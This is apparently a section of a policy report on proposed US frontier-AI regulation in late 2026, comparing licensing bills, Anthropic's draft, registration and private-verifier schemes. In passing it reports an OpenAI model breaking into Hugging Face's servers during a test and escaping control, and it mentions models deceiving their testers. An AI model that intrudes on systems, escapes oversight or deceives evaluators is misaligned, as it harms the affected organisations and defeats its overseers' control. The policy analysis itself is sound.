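- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for internal controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
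- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls in place, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance with the Accord.

The controls on unexpected access address a danger that approving releases would not. The OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July did so during a test, when no customer was using it. The Accord's auditors could also start work a year before Illinois's mandatory audits begin. But Illinois can sue a developer that skips its audit, while a company that misses a date under the Accord breaks no law. The government would have to use other powers against it, such as export controls or its own purchasing.

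## Proposals for a frontier AI licence and a regulator to issue it

No federal statute specifies when the government may block an AI model, and none makes the commitments in the White House Accord binding. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to change that. Most of the proposals would create a separate legal category for frontier developers, but only one would require companies to hold a licence in the strict sense.

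### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a similar framework. An independent oversight body would have licensed companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a developer would have had to test models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents.

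Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), distinguished between licensing deployment and licensing development. Under a deployment licence, a company may train any model but needs permission before making it widely available. Under a development licence, it needs permission before training starts. Only a development licence can prevent a theft during training or a dangerous internal use. But the regulator has to decide before the model exists, so it can examine the company's security and risk management but not what the model can do.

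Support for licensing faded quickly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the period when OpenAI advocated licences with a later period when the federal government opposed even state regulation of frontier AI. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". That year Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a narrower bill that would have required the Department of Energy to test advanced models before deployment. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a developer that refused to take part would have faced a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The test results would have helped the department develop future licensing procedures.

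### The federal proposals of late 2026

Three bills have received the most attention. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them with a draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately and with Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for AI charters.

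| Proposal | Trigger | Who evaluates and decides | Power to block | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for bigger spenders | Private verifiers evaluate; Commerce decides | Emergency orders | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | Private verifiers evaluate; Commerce decides | No release without approval | Stronger state laws survive |
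| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models, before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the companies; Commerce decides | Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | Stronger state laws survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers and their models | Private evaluators; a court must order any halt | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of severe harm | Overrides some state laws |
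| National AI Charter Act (framework) | Being an "AI company" | Congress or a new charter authority | No business without a charter; no high-risk system without approval | Stricter state rules allowed |

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require permission for each model rather than for the company. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime, but "model approval" is more exact. The Act would write into law what the government did informally with GPT-5.6 in June. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Schiff wants binding rules because voluntary restraint is hard to sustain when a company that slows down for safety risks falling behind its competitors.

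The SAFE AI Act does not require general approval, but Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, whereas the MONITOR Act requires approval at release. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Act's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

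The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that the July version counted AI spending by a developer and its affiliates over 36 months, so it combined a training compute trigger with the kind of entity trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. It would also have barred states from imposing their own duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan, a Democrat, reversed that clause on November 19, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill would not license developers or require model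 approval, and Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

### What happens when the regulator does nothing

Under model approval, a developer must wait until the regulator agrees, whereas under a veto it may go ahead unless the regulator objects. The difference matters most when an agency is short of staff. An agency that fell behind would let models through unexamined if it had only a veto, but would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones if its approval were required. The agency most likely to do this work, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, is small. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the budget of this body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at $15 million. If five developers each submitted four models a year, CAISI could spend at most $750,000 on each model, even if it did no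 other work.

A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, includes a review deadline meant to limit both problems. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes their American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency a covered model before releasing it, or before releasing a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

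This is model approval with a time limit. It would have spared OpenAI the open-ended wait it faced in June, but a model that is hard to assess could reach the public simply because 60 days was too short to review it. A better rule might let the agency ask a court for more time if it could show evidence of a serious danger.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, but it would not require any approval. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year to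 be covered.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have applied to that attack. It covers incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to third parties. The attack began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released.

### Anthropic's draft and the company's later position

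Anthropic's draft bill became public in October, when Politico obtained it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out the main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. If they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they would have 72 hours to report it.

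A halt under Anthropic's draft would require a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. These terms resemble the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, which determines the risks a company must plan for. The draft instead uses them to determine when the government may act, and a court would have to agree.

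Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That is probably right if the government's use of export controls in June was lawful, because Commerce then needed neither a judge nor a published finding. Anthropic's obvious interest in preventing another such order doesn't make clear limits wrong. The word "imminent" is a more serious problem, because evaluators may find that a model deceives its testers, which is alarming, without being able to show that a disaster is close.

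On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for a power to block the training or use of a model whose capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Under his proposal, states could adopt stricter rules, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused. Amodei also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to improve later ones.

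Some legislators think any system of permissions is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### Jayapal's charter for AI companies

Of these proposals, only Jayapal's framework would require a licence to be an AI company. It copies the bank charter. As Broadband Breakfast describes the plan, a company worth less than $1 billion would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, and a company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Charters would need renewal every ten years. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. High-risk systems would need separate approval after tests in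 isolated government facilities, so the plan combines developer licensing with model approval.

The charter would cover risks in training, because the authority could act against the company at any stage of its models' development. Approval by Congress is the weakest part of the plan. A start-up whose valuation rose from $900 million to $1.1 billion in a funding round would need Congress to approve it, even though its models had not changed. Congress once chartered a national bank in this way. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832, and the bank's future became an election issue. A specialist agency would attract less publicity and be better able to assess a security audit.

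None of the bills is close to becoming law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that Democrats will have a new opportunity when they take control of Congress in January, with possible help from sceptical Republicans, but says President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse with the old Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

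### Why existing categories leave a gap

Much of the danger arises before any sector regulator has a reason to investigate. Suppose a developer trains a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers and uses it only for its own research. A medical regulator has no device to examine, and a bank supervisor has no bank that depends on the model. A thief could still copy the weights, or the model could escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July. State laws require the largest developers to plan for these events, but states cannot reject a weak plan.

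The shortage of expertise is another reason for a specialist body. AP quotes Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, saying that as models become more powerful "it's harder to conduct oversight of them". Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. If the bank, drug and aviation regulators each tried to build such a team, they would compete for the same people. A single team could test a model for hacking ability once and share the result with all three regulators.

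Neither argument shows that a developer needs permission in advance. Congress could create a category with reporting duties and rely on lawsuits to punish carelessness. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when that is likely to fail. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should when the possible harm is greater than its assets:

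expected payment = *p* × min(*L*, *W*), while expected harm = *p* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance of a disaster in a given year, *L* is the damage and *W* is what the company is worth. Take a developer worth $100 billion whose model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the company expects to pay only $100 million a year. A security programme that removed the danger for $500 million a year would be well worth the money for society, but the company would spend more than it saved.

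Shavell also noted that companies often know more than regulators about their own risks and the cost of reducing them, which is a reason to prefer liability. Both considerations apply to frontier AI, since the damage could exceed any developer's assets and the developer knows far more about its models than the government does. A regulator that required approval but could not test models would therefore cause delay and add little safety.

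The case for prior approval is strongest where a developer can't undo its decision. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator could reasonably require approval before a company publishes the weights of a highly capable model, and use reporting requirements and emergency powers for models that stay under the company's control. A model's hacking ability complicates this division, because attackers can do a lot of damage with the model in the hours before the developer withdraws it.

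### Regulators that already cover uses of AI

Opponents of a new category point out that existing agencies already regulate most of the harm AI can do. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans must follow lending law, and a company that sells AI to diagnose cancer must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration. These agencies know their industries, and a new AI regulator would give many firms a second supervisor for the same product. In the EU, a crypto firm can already face two supervisors for transferring a single token.

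The objection works well against a licence covering every use of AI, but less well against one covering only what sector regulators miss. The FDA can check whether a diagnostic tool finds tumours, but it has no reason to ask whether the underlying model can also design a pathogen. Congress could avoid much of the duplication by limiting the new regulator to severe risks from the model itself and leaving lending and medical diagnosis to the agencies that understand them. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework makes a similar distinction for its federal safety standards. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, these standards would apply to systems capable of catastrophic harm. The framework deals separately with human oversight in employment, health care and credit.

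Some existing agencies have skills that a new one would lack. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations don't have the capacity or the security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a reason to involve the National Security Agency whichever category Congress chooses.

### The cost to smaller developers

Obtaining a licence costs large and small developers roughly the same, so licensing can protect companies already in the market. Suppose each review costs a developer $5 million in staff, lawyers and testing. That adds 5% to the cost of a model trained for $100 million, but 0.1% to the cost of one trained for $5 billion. Large companies can also wait more easily for approval. A 60-day review delays revenue, and a start-up with three months' cash might not survive the delay.

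A high compute threshold addresses much of this concern. Almost nobody can afford to train a model above 10²⁶ operations, and a company that spends $100 million on computing can also pay for a review. The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers would further reduce the burden on smaller developers above that threshold. Jayapal's framework has no such protection, since it would require every AI company to have a charter, whatever its size.

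But a high trigger doesn't help the company about to challenge the leaders, which is the one competition most depends on. If Goldstein and Salib are right that rivals can match a leading model about six months later, a 60-day review takes up a third of that interval. The gap between leader and challenger stays the same if both face the same delay, but the challenger falls further behind if the leader launched before the law took effect, or if an overworked agency reviews familiar companies first. A fixed deadline and a public queue would prevent the agency from favouring familiar companies in this way.

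### Capture by companies and by politicians

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they supervise. Scarce expertise makes this more likely, because the agency must hire from the industry, consult it and often trust its data. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had the engineers. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators criticised the agency for understanding so little about the flight control software involved.

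The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies so that they would not have to rely on what executives choose to show them. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs, one of the sponsors, objecting that companies now "write their own rules". Banking shows that access alone is not enough. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has long kept examiners inside the largest banks, and a review it commissioned from the finance professor David Beim in 2009 found them too deferential to the people they examined. Rotating evaluators between companies and restricting the jobs they can take afterwards would reduce this risk but make them harder to recruit.

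A regulator that is independent of companies may still be influenced by politicians. If it decides which models may be released, it could favour the president's allies, as critics feared when the government kept its list of trusted partners secret. Published criteria and written reasons address both corporate and political influence, because rivals, journalists and judges can then compare how the agency treated similar models.

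Capture can also happen without a regulator. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to ensure that the government, not AI companies, sets binding safety standards. Under state law, each company writes its own safety framework, which gives it more influence over its rules than it would have by lobbying an agency.

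### Definitions that go out of date

Any law that sets a threshold in computing operations will become outdated, as the export controls on supercomputers did. If the threshold then covers too many models, a reporting duty only makes companies fill in unnecessary forms, but a licence requirement stops them from releasing harmless products without approval.

Congress can expressly tell an agency to set and revise the threshold, which *Loper Bright* makes essential. Drafters can also avoid detailed safety standards. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* defends the July bill on similar grounds, since private verifiers can change their tests as models change.

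This reply is convincing about tests but less so about coverage. A verifier can adopt a new test in a week, but someone must still decide which companies have to hire one. That decision requires either a numerical threshold or an official's discretion, and the two can fail in different ways.

### Free speech and prior approval

US courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required cinemas to get a censor's approval for each film. The Court said a censor must decide within a short, fixed period, must go to court to stop a film, and must prove that the film is not protected speech.

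Whether these rules apply to AI depends on whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which concerned export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting model weights is weaker, since nobody can learn much from reading billions of numbers. A chatbot's answers look more like speech, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

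The government's best argument is that it would be regulating what a model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted the program's function rather than any idea it expressed. A rule against releasing models that can carry out cyberattacks would similarly target function. A court would probably strike down a rule against models that give answers officials consider false or offensive, because that rule would target content.

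*Freedman* therefore suggests how to write an approval law that could survive a First Amendment challenge even if a model does count as speech. Gottheimer's bill gives the government a fixed period to decide and allows release if it misses the deadline. Anthropic's draft requires a court to order any halt, which matches the *Freedman* rules most closely but is also the slowest procedure in an emergency. Congress could combine the two approaches by allowing a short emergency order that expires unless a judge extends it.

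Licensing the training of a model is easier to defend against free-speech objections than licensing its release, because a company that is still training a model has not yet communicated anything to anyone. Training is also the stage that existing regulation covers least.

### Registration with a power to exclude

Hadfield proposes a register that would let an agency shut off models already on the market. The agency would need less expertise at the start than a licensing regulator, because it would collect information from all developers and investigate only where something looked wrong. Start-ups also wouldn't have to wait for approval.

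The register's off-switch works by penalising commercial buyers. A bank or hospital would comply, but a criminal with a downloaded copy would not, and a developer that uses a model only for its own research has no buyer to penalise. Registration is therefore a good way to control commercial products, but a poor way to control the theft, internal use and publication of dangerous models. Adding both a duty to register before training and a power to order a halt would cover more of these cases, but would also make the register much more like a development licence.

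### Private regulators with a government licence

Hadfield has also proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses the regulators instead of the developers. The system has four steps:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model will help someone make a weapon.
2. Private companies apply for licences to act as regulators, and must show that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
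3. Each AI developer must choose one of the licensed regulators, pay it and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Competition among private regulators is supposed to produce better and cheaper oversight methods than a government agency would, and private regulators could pay salaries that attract scarce experts. The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this design. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares the Act's independent verification organisations to crash-test laboratories. The verifiers would monitor the largest developers' models and report at least twice a year to CAISI, which would decide how much risk is acceptable, with advice from national security agencies and others.

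The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield's answer is that the government could withdraw a regulator's licence, but this works only if the government can tell a lax regulator from a strict one.

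For rare disasters, results alone will not show the difference. Suppose the clients of a lax regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a strict one have a 0.1% chance. The chance that each regulator has a clean record after ten years is:

lax: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%; strict: 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99%

The lax regulator is ten times as dangerous but will most likely look just as good. Freedman wants verifiers to be accountable for "real-world outcomes". This makes sense for common failures, such as chatbots that give harmful advice to teenagers, but cannot work in the same way for catastrophes. The government would have to test the verifiers, for example by giving them models with hidden flaws and counting how many they found, and would need many of the experts that the system was meant to save it from hiring.

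A market also needs enough customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposal to build a network of private assessors, observes that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent. Third Way accepts either private assessors or government testing but argues that both depend on an adequately funded CAISI. With five customers, a verifier that lost one could lose a fifth of its market, which gives it a strong reason not to fail any of them. Congress could remove that incentive by having the government assign verifiers to developers and collect the fees, though this would eliminate most of the market.

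### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball, who wrote the entity-based proposal with Ramakrishnan, suggested a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). As in Hadfield's plan, the government would authorise private bodies to set standards. Each body would certify developers that chose to join it and met its standards, and courts would protect those developers from some lawsuits over harm that users caused with their models. A developer that broke the rules would lose this protection, and a body that certified carelessly could lose its authorisation.

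Ball objects to relying on lawsuits because judges and juries would decide what counts as reasonable care in AI case by case and state by state, after the harm has occurred. Private standards would be available in advance and could change more quickly. Ball's plan also avoids most of the free-speech problem, because nobody needs permission to release a model.

The plan's effect depends on how much developers fear being sued. A rich company has a lot to lose and would probably join. A small firm that has published a dangerous model may have so few assets that protection from lawsuits is worth almost nothing to it, for the reason Shavell gave. Once a company is certified, victims of misuse may be unable to recover their losses even if the standard proves too low. Under Amodei's November proposals, by contrast, a company that met every safety rule would remain liable under ordinary tort law.

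According to the Washington Examiner op-ed, states are starting to build voluntary markets for verification, which suit everyday risks such as unreliable business software but not catastrophic ones. A company that sells customer service software has a reason to seek a certificate, because its customers may ask for one. A developer that keeps its most powerful model for its own research has no customers asking for a certificate, so a voluntary scheme would cover that model only if the developer chose to include it.
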